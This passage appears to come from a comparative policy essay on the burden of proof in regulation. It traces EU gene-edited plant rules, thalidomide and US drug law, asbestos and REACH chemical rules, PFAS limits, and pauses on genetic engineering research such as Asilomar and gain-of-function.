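Member states may not ban NGT-1 plants. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* reports that, at Parliament's request, plants that tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides cannot qualify for this category. These two traits provoked the fight in the 1990s. The EU has moved towards the American principle of judging the product, but only for products that Europeans did not already dislike.

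EU governments narrowly approved the law on 21 April 2026. Approval required at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Eighteen of the 27 states, with 66.59% of the population, voted in favour, according to *EU Council approves deregulation of GMOs/NGTs* (2026) by Inf'OGM, a French outlet that opposes the law. Croatia, Hungary, Austria, Romania, Slovenia and Slovakia voted against, and Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained, which has the same effect as voting against. The population share exceeded the threshold by 1.59 points, or about seven million people, so the law would have failed if one more country the size of Portugal or Sweden had abstained.

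Germany abstained because its agriculture and environment ministers could not agree, according to Table.Media's *Reform of EU rules on genetic engineering* (2025). France had changed sides in December 2025, and it has about 15% of the EU's population, so the law could not have passed without French support. Denmark, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg also voted in favour, so all five governments that had blocked approvals in 1999 supported the new law.

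The industry's side was more united this time. Euroseeds' *Coalition of 30 agri-food organisations welcomes adoption of EU NGT Regulation* (2026) gives the shared position of organisations from across the food chain, whereas in 1999 the seed companies had been nearly alone. According to GMWatch, a campaign group, more than 350 food companies from 16 countries still asked for full labelling but did not get it. The public also seems to worry less. In 2010 about two-thirds of Europeans told Eurobarometer that GM food worried them, and in 2019 only 27% chose it as one of their main concerns about food. The different questions account for some of the fall.

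Opponents object mainly to the loss of precaution and choice. Austria argued that dropping all risk assessment for NGT-1 plants goes against the precautionary principle and that consumers have a right to know what they are buying, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts text governing use of new genomic techniques*. The argument from precaution is fairly weak for a plant that breeders could have produced by older methods and sold without any assessment. The argument from choice is stronger, because people can have reasons other than safety to avoid a product. Organic growers, whose customers expect them to avoid edited plants, will find it harder to do so without labels or a required detection test. ARGE Gentechnik-frei's *Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung* (2026), a statement from Austria's GM-free food sector, backs Slovakia's legal challenge in the Court of Justice. A group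 of German organic plant breeders has sued separately. Neither case had been decided by early December.

Whether a country is a democracy explains little of this history. Large democracies are among the countries that grow the most GM crops, but the EU's democracies have been among the strictest in the world. China was slower than the United States for as long as its leaders thought the public would object. Democracy may have affected how countries restrained the crops more than how much they did so. Europeans and Indians could argue about the crops in public and in court, while Chinese farmers did not learn the results of their government's trials.

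Europe kept its restrictions on older GM crops for more than 25 years while its competitors went ahead, longer than most sceptics of democratic restraint would have expected. But it gave up little by doing so, because it could buy GM feed from the Americas and few shoppers noticed any difference in price. China held back under the same conditions. Both began to relax their rules in 2023, when their governments started to treat plant breeding as a matter of security and economic competition. The EU's regulation is meant to create a more "competitive agri-food sector", according to the European Parliament's summary (2026). China's farm plan of June 2026 supports gene editing to make the country's food supply more secure, according to *China's new plan to feed 1.4 billion people* (Nurmamat, 2026).

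## Medicines and industrial chemicals: testing before or after sale

Europe required the developers of GM crops to show that their products were safe, while the United States mostly let the crops onto the market unless officials saw a problem. For decades, however, the United States regulated medicines more strictly than Europe did. It also treated medicines and industrial chemicals in opposite ways, although both can end up in people's bodies. A drug company had to convince the FDA that a medicine was safe and effective before selling it, whereas a chemical company could usually keep selling a substance until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proved it dangerous.

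The rules differ in who bears the burden of proof. Under one, the state must show that a product is harmful, and under the other, the maker must show that it is safe. This matters most when there is little evidence either way. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 substances are harmful and that a test always identifies them. If the state must prove harm and can test a tenth of the substances in a decade, it will find about 5 of the harmful ones, and people will go on using the other 45. If the makers must prove safety and decide to test 800 of the substances, all the harmful ones will be kept off the market, but so will about 190 harmless ones that nobody thought worth testing. The second rule is better if the harm is severe, and worse if the 190 include valuable medicines.

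### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide, a sedative, in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Companies marketed it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe until November 1961, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*. The drug damaged the limbs, eyes, ears or internal organs of at least 10,000 children. For West Germany alone, WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) puts the number at more than 2,500, while Nemec and Olszynko-Gryn's *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* (2021) puts it at some 5,000.

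| Country | Regime | Check before sale around 1960 | Thalidomide |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Democracy | No effective one | On sale 1957–61 |
| Britain | Democracy | None required by law | On sale 1958–61 |
| United States | Democracy | Maker had to show safety | Never approved |
| East Germany | Autocracy | Expert committee advised the health ministry | Never approved |

West Germany had the world's second-largest pharmaceutical industry, which its government held in high regard. In Britain, the Distillers Company sold thalidomide as an entirely safe treatment for the discomforts of pregnancy (*The health and quality of life of Thalidomide survivors as they age*). Both countries had free elections and a free press, but neither required a company to prove anything to a regulator before selling a drug.

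In 1937, a poisonous medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in the United States. Because of those deaths, a law passed the next year required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, though they could start selling if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days. Richardson-Merrell, which had the American licence for thalidomide, applied in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency in August, recalled in an oral history for the FDA that her supervisors gave her the application because they expected a sleeping pill to be easy.

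Kelsey and two colleagues found gaps in the chemistry, the animal studies and the trials on patients. Many of the doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. Each time the company sent more material, the reviewers declared the application incomplete, which paused the review deadline. Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had developed painful tingling in their hands and feet after taking thalidomide for a long time. The company's representative had also seen the letter but had not told her about it. Kelsey then asked what the drug might do to a fetus over several months. The company had studied its use only in late pregnancy. The company was impatient to start selling the drug because sedatives sold best at Christmas, and it was about to miss a second Christmas season.

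On 30 November 1961 the company told the FDA that Grünenthal was withdrawing thalidomide because of birth defects. Kelsey admitted she was very surprised. Her objections had been "really on theoretical grounds", since nobody had shown that the drug was safe. If the FDA had needed proof of harm, it could perhaps have demanded a warning about nerve damage, but it would have had no grounds to keep the drug off the market for the 14 months after the application arrived.

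The burden of proof allowed Kelsey to refuse the application but did not guarantee that she would. The agency had about a dozen medical officers reviewing drugs, some of them part-time, and a less sceptical one might have approved it. The law also barely restricted drugs still on trial. Richardson-Merrell had given thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors and told many of them not to bother much with records. The FDA did not learn how many doctors had received the drug until the spring of 1962. It found that these supplies had harmed ten children and that tablets from abroad had harmed at least seven more.

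East Germany's protection from thalidomide came from a committee of doctors, pharmacologists, pharmacists and industry representatives, which advised the health ministry on which drugs to register. *Documentation and assessment of adverse drug reactions* (Retzar, 2013) traces the committee's legal basis to 1949. In 2015 the Leibniz-Sozietät, a learned society in Berlin, celebrated the centenary of the committee's long-time chairman, Friedrich Jung, and one speaker credited the committee's strict scientific standards with preventing birth defects from thalidomide. The speakers were Jung's former colleagues, so they had reason to praise him. East Germany was also short of foreign currency, and rejecting a West German sedative saved money without hurting any local company. Some East German women still got the drug from the West, and at least a dozen had affected children.

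The committee was less successful once a drug was on sale. Retzar found that East German doctors reported fairly few side effects, even after the government made reporting compulsory in 1981, so officials often relied on experience abroad when deciding whether to withdraw a medicine. East Germany could keep out a dangerous drug by letting experts refuse it, but it depended partly on more open countries to discover the dangers of drugs it had let in. Franco's Spain, also an autocracy, had weak controls and allowed thalidomide to be widely available.

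### The scandal and the laws that followed

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about high prices and exaggerated claims. The FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, a short biography, credits the near disaster with helping his pending bill pass. President John F. Kennedy signed it on 10 October 1962 and handed Kelsey a pen, as a photograph in University of Chicago Magazine's *Keeping watch* shows.

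The law required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. It removed the time limit on the FDA's review, so a drug could no longer reach the market because an official had missed a deadline. It also let the agency supervise trials and stop them. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes Charles Hooper and David Henderson, who object that the law would have done little or nothing to prevent the original tragedy. They are right about the proof of effectiveness, since thalidomide did help people sleep and the old law had already kept it off the American market. But most of the known American victims were harmed through drug trials, which the new rules did address.

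Far more children had suffered in West Germany, which changed its rules more slowly. A criminal trial of Grünenthal employees ended in 1970 with a settlement and no convictions. According to Nemec and Olszynko-Gryn, the court's final ruling shifted the burden of proof, at least in theory, because companies would have to withdraw a drug if there was doubt about whether it caused birth defects. Little changed in practice. From 1967 some doctors suspected that Duogynon, a hormone pill and injection that women used as a pregnancy test, also caused birth defects. Sweden banned such tests in 1972, Norway in 1973, the United States in 1975 and Britain in 1978, but the maker, Schering, kept Duogynon on the West German market until 1981. Scientists still disagree about whether it did any harm. DRZE's *Contergan* dates West Germany's legal requirement for more extensive safety checks to 1978.

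The number of victims therefore does not explain how strict each country became. The United States had an agency that already reviewed drugs, a bill already before Congress, and a heroine whose story was easy to tell. In West Germany, the medical profession and its associations were responsible for much of drug safety, and they had close ties to the industry.

### What the 1962 law cost

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, made the best-known attempt to measure the price of this caution. Companies had introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active ingredients a year in the United States between 1951 and 1962. From 1963 to 1970 the average was 16.1. To estimate how many drugs there would have been without the law, Peltzman fitted an equation to the years from 1948 to 1962:

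new drugs in a year = a + bX + cP − kN

X and P are the logarithms of the amounts of prescriptions and doctors' services that people had recently bought, and N is the number of drugs that companies had already introduced. The regression estimates the other letters. In this model, a growing market makes companies want more drugs to sell, and each year they close part of the gap between the number they want and the number they have. The estimate of k, the share of the gap they close each year, was 0.672, so if companies wanted ten more drugs than they had, they would introduce about seven in the first year and two in the next.

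Given the drug market of the 1960s, the equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year. Actual introductions fell short by 25 a year, and Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the law. He then estimated how much patients would have gained from the missing drugs and subtracted the money the law had saved them from wasting on useless ones. The net loss was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on all drug spending. This estimate left out any effect on safety, which Peltzman treated elsewhere.

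The size of the effect is doubtful. The equation rests on only 15 years of data, and the number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman's equation accounts for that fall, but with so few observations it could easily miss another cause that continued into the 1960s. A comparison with Britain gives a smaller effect, a relative fall of 54% rather than the 66% the equation implies for the same years. The United States had 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 and 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. Peltzman thought this comparison understated the effect, because companies that sold in both countries would have developed fewer drugs for Britain too.

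Peltzman may also have underestimated how many drugs were useless. When the FDA applied the new standard to medicines already on sale, it found by 1984 that 1,051 of 3,443 products were not effective. Doctors had been prescribing many of them for years, so the market had not reliably removed them.

Peltzman counted drugs that never appeared, but others reached American patients late. A 1979 article in *Regulation*, a magazine then published by the American Enterprise Institute, reported that British doctors got several new drugs for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, while the FDA approved none. High blood pressure causes strokes, so the delay probably caused deaths, though few of the victims can have known about it. Officials had little reason to welcome research on such losses, and a 1977 essay in the same magazine says that attempts to measure them met an "exceedingly chilly reception."

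### Faster approval

AIDS patients knew which drugs they were waiting for. In October 1988 more than a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand quicker access to experimental treatments. In 1992 the agency introduced accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, and confirm later that patients live longer or feel better. That year Congress also let the FDA charge companies fees to fund more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. The typical review time soon fell from about two years to about one. By the 2000s the FDA usually approved new drugs before its European counterpart did.

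Speed sometimes had drawbacks. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed it raised the risk of heart attacks. Some companies also took many years to finish studies they had promised in return for accelerated approval. Covid vaccines are the best argument for speed. The FDA authorised the first one in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. *Peltzman Revisited*, which returns to the 1973 question with newer data, estimates that this acceleration had "unprecedented net benefits".

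American and European governments have continued to ease drug approval. In 2025 the FDA began offering some companies a decision within one to two months for drugs it considered national priorities, instead of the usual ten to twelve. In February 2026 its leaders said that one major trial, rather than two, would normally be enough for approval. European negotiators agreed in December 2025 to shorten the EU's scientific assessment of a new medicine from 210 days to 180. These changes reduce the time or evidence required for approval, but the maker still has to supply the evidence.

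### Chemicals and the 1976 law

President Gerald Ford signed the Toxic Substances Control Act in October 1976. About 62,000 chemicals were in use when it took effect, and all could stay on the market without a review. To restrict one, the EPA had to show that it posed an "unreasonable risk", consider the cost to industry, and choose the least burdensome measure that would protect people adequately. Judges could overturn the restriction if they did not find "substantial evidence" for it, a more demanding standard than they apply to most federal rules.

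The EPA often could not get this evidence. To require a company to test a chemical, it usually had to show that the chemical might be dangerous or that large amounts were reaching people or the environment. It then had to write a formal rule, which took years. By 2005 the agency had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 substances. A company had to notify the EPA 90 days before it began producing a new chemical, but it did not have to test the chemical first. About 85% of these notices contained no test data on health or safety.

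If the EPA did nothing in those 90 days, production could start. The FDA had faced a similar time limit in 1960, but Kelsey could stop the clock by saying that the company's evidence was inadequate. An EPA official with no evidence had much weaker grounds to object.

### The asbestos ruling

Asbestos should have been easy to regulate, because scientists knew long before 1976 that its fibres cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. The EPA worked on a rule for ten years, and in July 1989 it ordered companies to phase out almost all asbestos products by 1997. Manufacturers sued, and in October 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of the rule in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*.

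The EPA expected the whole ban to cost between $450 million and $800 million over 13 years and to save 202 lives, or 148 if lives saved in the future count for less than lives saved now. That is roughly $2 million to $5 million per life. The judges looked at individual products, and for some of these the EPA's own estimates of the cost per life were much higher.

| Product | Lives saved | Cost | Cost per life saved |
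|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |
| Roof coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |

The judges remarked that swallowed toothpicks would kill about twice as many people over the same period as these three bans would save. The comparison was fair, but it applied to only a small part of the rule. Without the three products, the rule would cost about $250 million to $360 million and save at least 140 lives, or no more than about $2.6 million per life. Most of the benefit would come from banning asbestos in brakes.

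The court overturned the ban on brakes as well, partly because the EPA had not properly studied whether cars with other kinds of brakes would crash more often. The court also objected that the agency had compared the ban only with doing nothing. The 1976 law listed seven kinds of measure, from bans to warning labels and notices to buyers, and the EPA had to show that the milder ones would not be enough.

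This second comparison can change the result. Suppose a ban on a product would save ten lives for $50 million, or $5 million each, while strict workplace controls would save eight lives for $10 million. Choosing the ban over the controls would save two more lives for another $40 million, or $20 million each, so the ban can look reasonable compared with doing nothing but wasteful compared with the controls.

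The comparison is sound economics, and a regulator with unlimited time should make it. But the EPA had to make it for every product and every milder measure, and each missing study counted against the ban. Companies did not have to show that asbestos brakes were safe or that drivers needed them. Under the rules for medicines, the same gaps in the evidence would have kept the brakes off the market.

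After this defeat, the EPA did not ban another existing chemical under the 1976 law for more than 25 years. American use of asbestos still fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to a few hundred tonnes a year by the mid-2010s, largely because hundreds of thousands of people sued the companies that had exposed them to it. The courts restrained its use only after many people had fallen ill. The EU agreed in 1999 to ban nearly all remaining uses of asbestos by 2005.

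### Why medicines and chemicals got opposite rules

Harm from drugs is easier to trace than harm from industrial chemicals because doctors know which patients took a drug and when. Thalidomide also caused such rare and striking injuries that doctors could connect them with a single product within a few years. Asbestos diseases usually appear 20 to 50 years after exposure, and the illnesses caused by most other chemicals have many possible causes. If a solvent raises the number of cancers in a city from 4,000 to 4,010, nobody can tell which ten people it harmed, and politicians face little pressure to act without identifiable victims.

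Industry opposed strict rules in both cases, but it had more to lose from testing chemicals. A successful drug can earn enough under patent to pay for large trials, and official approval helps persuade doctors to prescribe it. Many industrial chemicals are cheap goods sold between manufacturers, and a long series of animal tests could cost more than a small product earns. Wilson's scheme puts the rules for both products in the same category, because they impose costs on a few companies to protect many people, so it cannot explain the difference between them without the publicity that thalidomide provided.

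The design of the laws then preserved this difference. In 1938 Congress had given the FDA the power to refuse drugs, and in 1962 it made the agency check old medicines against the new standard. In 1976 it let old chemicals stay on the market without a similar review. A new drug couldn't be sold until an official approved it, while an old chemical could be sold unless an official acted. Drug companies therefore had to produce evidence, whereas companies that sold old chemicals had a reason not to test them, since a bad result could only hurt them.

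### The 2016 reform

Congress amended the chemicals law in June 2016, and the House passed the final bill by 403 votes to 12. The chemical industry supported the bill because states had begun to write their own rules, and companies preferred a single federal system that would override some of them. Under the amended law, the EPA no longer has to choose the least burdensome measure. It ignores costs when deciding whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, and weighs them only when choosing what to do about the risk. It must review existing chemicals on a timetable and reach a decision on each new chemical before production starts, and it can order tests more easily.

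By the end of 2024 the EPA had issued rules on five of the first ten chemicals it reviewed. One rule, issued in March 2024, banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies still imported. Eight chlorine plants still used it, and some got up to 12 years to change their equipment. Industry groups challenged the ban in the same appeals court that had overturned the first ban. In June 2025 the EPA, by then under Trump, said it would reconsider the ban. About three weeks later, after public criticism, it said it would not rewrite the rule.

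The state still has to prove that an existing chemical poses a risk, although it now has better tools to do so. At a rate of five rules in eight years, the EPA would need about 1,600 years to regulate 1,000 chemicals. Reviews could speed up, and most chemicals may need no restrictions, but a system that reviews old chemicals a few at a time will miss many harmful ones for a long time.

### No data, no market

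Like the United States, Europe exempted chemicals already on the market when it introduced testing for new ones in 1981. The exemption covered about 100,000 substances, and by the early 2000s officials had selected only about 140 of these for detailed assessment. The two diverged in December 2006, when the EU adopted a regulation called REACH (registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals).

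One article of the regulation is headed "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply information on its hazards. Larger quantities require more tests. Companies had until 2010, 2013 or 2018 to register chemicals already on the market, depending on the quantity and the danger. By the last deadline they had registered more than 21,000 substances.

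Companies and governments lobbied hard against REACH. A study for the Federation of German Industries warned that in the worst case Germany could lose 2.35 million jobs. In 2003 the leaders of Britain, France and Germany told the European Commission in a joint letter that the plan endangered the chemical industry's competitiveness. The US State Department instructed its embassies to raise objections with European governments. The companies weakened the law but did not stop it. Most polymers, the long molecules that make up plastics, were exempt from registration, and substances produced in the smallest quantities, which were the most numerous, required much less information. Germany did not suffer job losses close to the study's worst case after the law passed.

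Europe acted before America on industrial chemicals partly because Sweden, which had stricter rules than most of the EU when it joined in 1995, pressed the other members to catch up. Distrust of official assurances after mad cow disease probably helped too. The Commission also wanted one set of rules for the single market, and once it had proposed them, it was easier for companies to negotiate the details than to keep the old system. Victims and lobbying cannot explain why Europe moved first, because it had no chemical equivalent of thalidomide and its chemical industry was at least as powerful as America's.

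A chemical can be registered without anyone checking its data. In 2018 German officials reported that about a third of the registrations they had examined for the highest-volume chemicals did not meet the legal requirements. The companies could usually keep selling while the agency asked for better information, which often took years. In practice, the "no data, no market" rule has so far stopped companies from selling without a registration, but has often let them sell with a poor one.

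The burden of proof under REACH also depends on the procedure. For a general restriction, the authorities must still show that a chemical poses an unacceptable risk. For a list of about 60 especially dangerous substances, a company needs an authorisation to continue a use. In 2019 the EU's General Court annulled an authorisation for two lead-based pigments that Sweden had challenged. For these pigments the applicant had to show that no suitable alternatives existed, and the court held that the Commission could not grant an authorisation while this remained uncertain. In the American asbestos case, uncertainty about alternatives had counted in favour of the product.

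China's rules, like the old American ones, distinguish new chemicals from existing ones. Since 2021 a company that wants to make or import a substance missing from the official inventory of about 46,000 must register it first. For ten tonnes or more a year it must submit test data and a risk assessment, while for less than one tonne a simple filing is enough. Existing substances are exempt from this registration, although the government restricts some of the most harmful. On paper, China's autocratic government requires more from makers of new chemicals than the United States did before 2016, but less from makers of existing ones than Europe does.

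### Forever chemicals

PFAS are a family of thousands of synthetic chemicals that repel water and grease and withstand heat. Companies have used them since the 1940s in non-stick pans, waterproof clothing, firefighting foam and the manufacture of computer chips. They are called "forever chemicals" because they hardly break down in nature, and some of them build up in the human body. PFOA, one of the best studied, was among the substances that the 1976 law left in use.

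American regulators learned much of what they know about PFOA from a lawsuit. Residents near a DuPont factory in West Virginia sued over their drinking water, and a 2004 settlement paid for a health study of about 69,000 people. By 2012, a panel of scientists had found a probable link between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. The case connected a diffuse hazard to identifiable victims, decades after DuPont's own researchers had begun to worry about the chemical.

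In April 2024 the EPA limited PFOA and a related chemical, PFOS, to 4 nanograms each per litre of drinking water. Since January 2026 the EU has required its members either to keep the combined total of 20 PFAS below 100 nanograms per litre or to apply a separate limit on all PFAS together. Water with 20 nanograms of PFOA per litre and no other PFAS would meet the European standards but contain five times what the American limit allows. The United States is therefore stricter about these two chemicals in drinking water, although its general law is weaker.

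Water companies do not have to meet the American limit yet. In May 2025 the EPA announced that it would keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS but planned to give utilities until 2031 to meet them, two years longer than before. It also planned to drop the limits on several other PFAS. Some states, meanwhile, have added restrictions. Minnesota banned PFAS in 11 kinds of product, including cookware and cosmetics, from January 2025. France banned them in cosmetics, ski wax and most clothing a year later.

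European governments have also become more worried about costs. In 2020 the Commission promised to make REACH stricter, then repeatedly postponed its proposal, and by 2025 it was presenting the revision as a simplification that would help industry compete. In July 2025 it proposed looser rules on chemical labels and cosmetics. High energy prices and Chinese competition had closed European chemical plants, which gave the companies a stronger argument than in 2003.

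The largest European plan to restrict PFAS is still under review. In early 2023 Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Norway proposed restricting more than 10,000 PFAS as a single group. Regulating them one at a time would be impractical, and it would let companies replace each banned chemical with a similar, untested one. The proposal drew more than 5,600 comments, many from manufacturers who said they had no substitute for PFAS in medical devices, batteries or computer chips. In August 2025 the five countries published a revised version that includes options for letting some industries continue using PFAS under strict emission controls. The European Chemicals Agency planned to complete its scientific opinions in 2026, after which the Commission must draft a restriction and the member states must vote on it.

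## Genetic engineering research: pauses, rules and their removal

Rules on medicines and chemicals mostly limit what companies may sell. Limits on research itself are rarer, and are the closest parallel to slowing AI development. Since 1974, scientists, a city council, a court and two American administrations have each halted some genetic engineering research. The halts that have ended lasted between seven months and a little over three years.

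### The scientists' pause of 1974

Recombinant DNA combines genes from different species. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning such work with a monkey tumour virus. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, a colleague feared for the laboratory's staff, and Berg postponed the work because he could not be sure they were safe. Other researchers soon raised similar worries. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment until they understood the hazards better.

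The people who asked for the pause had a lot to lose from it. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* notes that Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the basic method, both signed the letter. Their universities applied for a patent on the method that November. Some Europeans suspected a trick. In *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025) quote the Zürich biologist Charles Weissmann, who had heard a colleague say that the Americans had got the first results themselves and were now setting up "a closed shop" by asking others to stop. Even so, every laboratory seems to have complied. No law required it, but few laboratories could do the experiments, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for most of the American ones.

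In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with several lawyers and 16 journalists. Most of the scientists agreed that the research should resume under strict rules. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that matched each kind of experiment to a level of containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories with airlocks, and banned a few kinds.

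Much of the postponed work could therefore restart after seven months, but some of it was delayed far longer. The 1976 guidelines allowed certain experiments only at the highest level of containment, which hardly any American laboratory could provide. The NIH did not ease these requirements until December 1978, almost four and a half years after Berg's letter. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert took its work on the human insulin gene to a high-containment laboratory in England. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded, built its insulin gene from chemicals, a method the guidelines treated more leniently, and succeeded first.

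The pause did little to delay the first product. The FDA approved Genentech's insulin, sold by Eli Lilly, in October 1982, only eight years after the letter. The review took five months when the average was 31.5 months, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Happy 43rd birthday, GMO insulin* (2025).

### Cambridge and Congress

Two weeks after the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, decided they were not enough. Harvard planned to build a laboratory there for some of the more hazardous work, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci wanted to ban the research from the city. In July 1976 the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the moratorium covered only experiments at the two highest levels of containment.

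The council later extended the halt by four months and asked a board of citizens to study the question. The board recommended allowing the work under the NIH guidelines with some extra precautions. In February 1977 the council unanimously adopted an ordinance along these lines. The Harvard Crimson, the university's student newspaper, reported that even Vellucci voted for it. Cambridge Day, a local news outlet, credits the debate with leading to the city's biotechnology boom. Clear rules may have reassured companies, but being close to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would have attracted them anyway.

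The guidelines applied only to research with NIH money, so companies could ignore them. In 1977 members of Congress proposed making similar rules binding on everyone. Many researchers had asked for such a law that spring because they feared a patchwork of local bans. Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* reports that they turned against Senator Edward Kennedy's version, which would have created a national commission of 11 members, six of them non-biologists. Researchers also feared that the law would let states and cities impose stricter limits. Harvard lobbied for federal standards, and The Harvard Crimson attributed much of the university's determination to its friction with the city of Cambridge.

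None of the federal bills became law, partly because of lobbying and partly because the case for a law was getting weaker. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, reported at the time that new findings had convinced several of the people who first raised the alarm that scientists could do the research in complete safety. Those people had joined the effort to stop the strictest provisions.

### New evidence or competition?

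Between 1977 and 1979 the NIH relaxed most of its rules. Cassata and de Chadarevian trace much of the pressure to the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), a private association of leading scientists, which feared that Europe would fall further behind the United States. In February 1976, before the NIH issued its guidelines, an EMBO committee called them "the upper limit of stringency necessary". Weissmann wrote to the NIH that the limited evidence did not justify anything tighter, although two years earlier Berg and his colleagues had treated the same lack of evidence as a reason to stop.

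Competition then pushed toward looser rules. In December 1977 EMBO's executive secretary, John Tooze, told an NIH hearing that the American rules were too strict, and *The New York Times* reported that Europeans were already doing studies that Americans could not. A month later the NIH and EMBO held a joint workshop in England, where virologists concluded that work with isolated viral genes was no more dangerous than work with the whole virus, and usually less so. The NIH adopted most of their recommendations in December 1978. The NIH also suggested in the revised guidelines that anyone who wanted special precautions should have to justify them, which moved the burden of proof away from the researchers.

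The change had real evidence behind it, since biologists had come to agree that the weakened bacteria most of them used were safe. But the people assessing the evidence also wanted to do the experiments, and they didn't wait for all the results. EMBO had designed its own test of the risk, partly to get the rules loosened, but its results arrived in 1980, more than a year after the NIH had already loosened the rules. Relaxing the rules was reasonable given the evidence, but it happened quickly because of fear of falling behind. A high-containment laboratory that Europeans had begun building in Heidelberg in response to the scare was soon obsolete.

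The scientists turned out to be right. By 1982, according to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, laboratory work with recombinant DNA had proved generally safe, and the NIH committee that oversaw it was running out of things to do. We cannot tell from this whether the scientists would have kept the rules if the tests had gone badly.

### The insulin plant in Frankfurt

West German companies had a much harder time. In the mid-1980s Hoechst, one of the country's largest chemical and drug companies, applied to make human insulin in Frankfurt with genetically engineered bacteria. Environmental groups objected. The Scientist's *Biotech Plant Draws Fire in Germany* reports that state officials approved the second stage of the $40 million project, then almost immediately reversed themselves, and that Hoechst's chairman called the reversal "terrifying" and "ridiculous".

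The dispute lasted so long partly because West Germany had no law on genetic engineering. Its government had considered one in the late 1970s, and EMBO's committee had opposed it. In November 1989 a court in Kassel ordered Hoechst to stop building the plant. Los Angeles Times' *P.M. BRIEFING : W. German Gene Plant Blocked* quotes the judges as saying that companies could not build or operate such plants as long as parliament "does not specifically allow the use of gene technology". The lack of a law had the opposite effect in the United States, where companies had been free to go ahead because Congress passed none.

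After parliament passed a law in June 1990, Hoechst still needed further permits. The Pharma Letter's *HOECHST GO-AHEAD FOR GENTECH PLANT* (1994) reported that officials approved the construction and operation of the whole plant only in June 1994, after considering the application for more than two years. Full production began in the late 1990s, more than ten years after Hoechst first applied. By then diabetics in many countries had been injecting insulin from engineered bacteria for well over a decade, so no one can have learned much about the risk from most of the delay. The delay mainly hurt Hoechst and its workers, because German diabetics could use imported or animal insulin.

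The United States and Germany were both federal democracies with strong courts, and their scientists attended the same meetings. The early American debate took place mostly among scientists and their main funder. The German debate came later, when the Green party was in parliament and campaigners had learned from the fight over nuclear reactors how to use licensing and lawsuits.

### Embryo research in Britain and Germany

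In 1990 Britain passed a law to license research on human embryos, while Germany banned it. A British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock had proposed in 1984 that researchers be allowed to study embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation. Many members of parliament were appalled, and in February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill to ban the research. The bill failed only because its opponents used up the time for debate. Scientists and families affected by inherited diseases then campaigned for five years, and in April 1990 the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow the work. A new public authority has licensed each project since 1991.

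Under Germany's law, using an embryo for any purpose except its own preservation was a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. The memory of Nazi medical experiments strongly influenced the debate and united people who agreed on little else, including Catholic conservatives, feminists and Greens.

These laws were meant mainly to protect embryos, not the public, so they are weak evidence about trading speed for safety. They do show that two democracies with the same science can settle a question in opposite ways and keep to their decisions for more than three decades. Germany also benefited from work it did not allow at home. From 2002 it let researchers import embryonic stem cells that others had produced before that year, and in 2008 it moved the cut-off date to May 2007. European farmers similarly import GM feed that they are not allowed to grow.

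### The American pause on virus research

Gain-of-function research alters infectious agents in ways that can make them more contagious or harmful. Its defenders hope it will help them predict how viruses evolve and design vaccines in time. In 2011 scientists announced that they had made a bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. After an outcry, researchers studying the virus voluntarily halted their work for about a year, until January 2013. New government policies followed a month later, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

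In October 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, the Obama administration stopped funding new gain-of-function work on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe lung diseases. It also asked researchers with existing funds to pause. The halt affected 21 projects at first, but the NIH later exempted ten. During the pause, the government commissioned a long study of the risks and benefits. In December 2017, the Trump administration lifted the pause and introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals. Only a handful of proposals went through this review in its first five years, because the NIH decided which ones to send.

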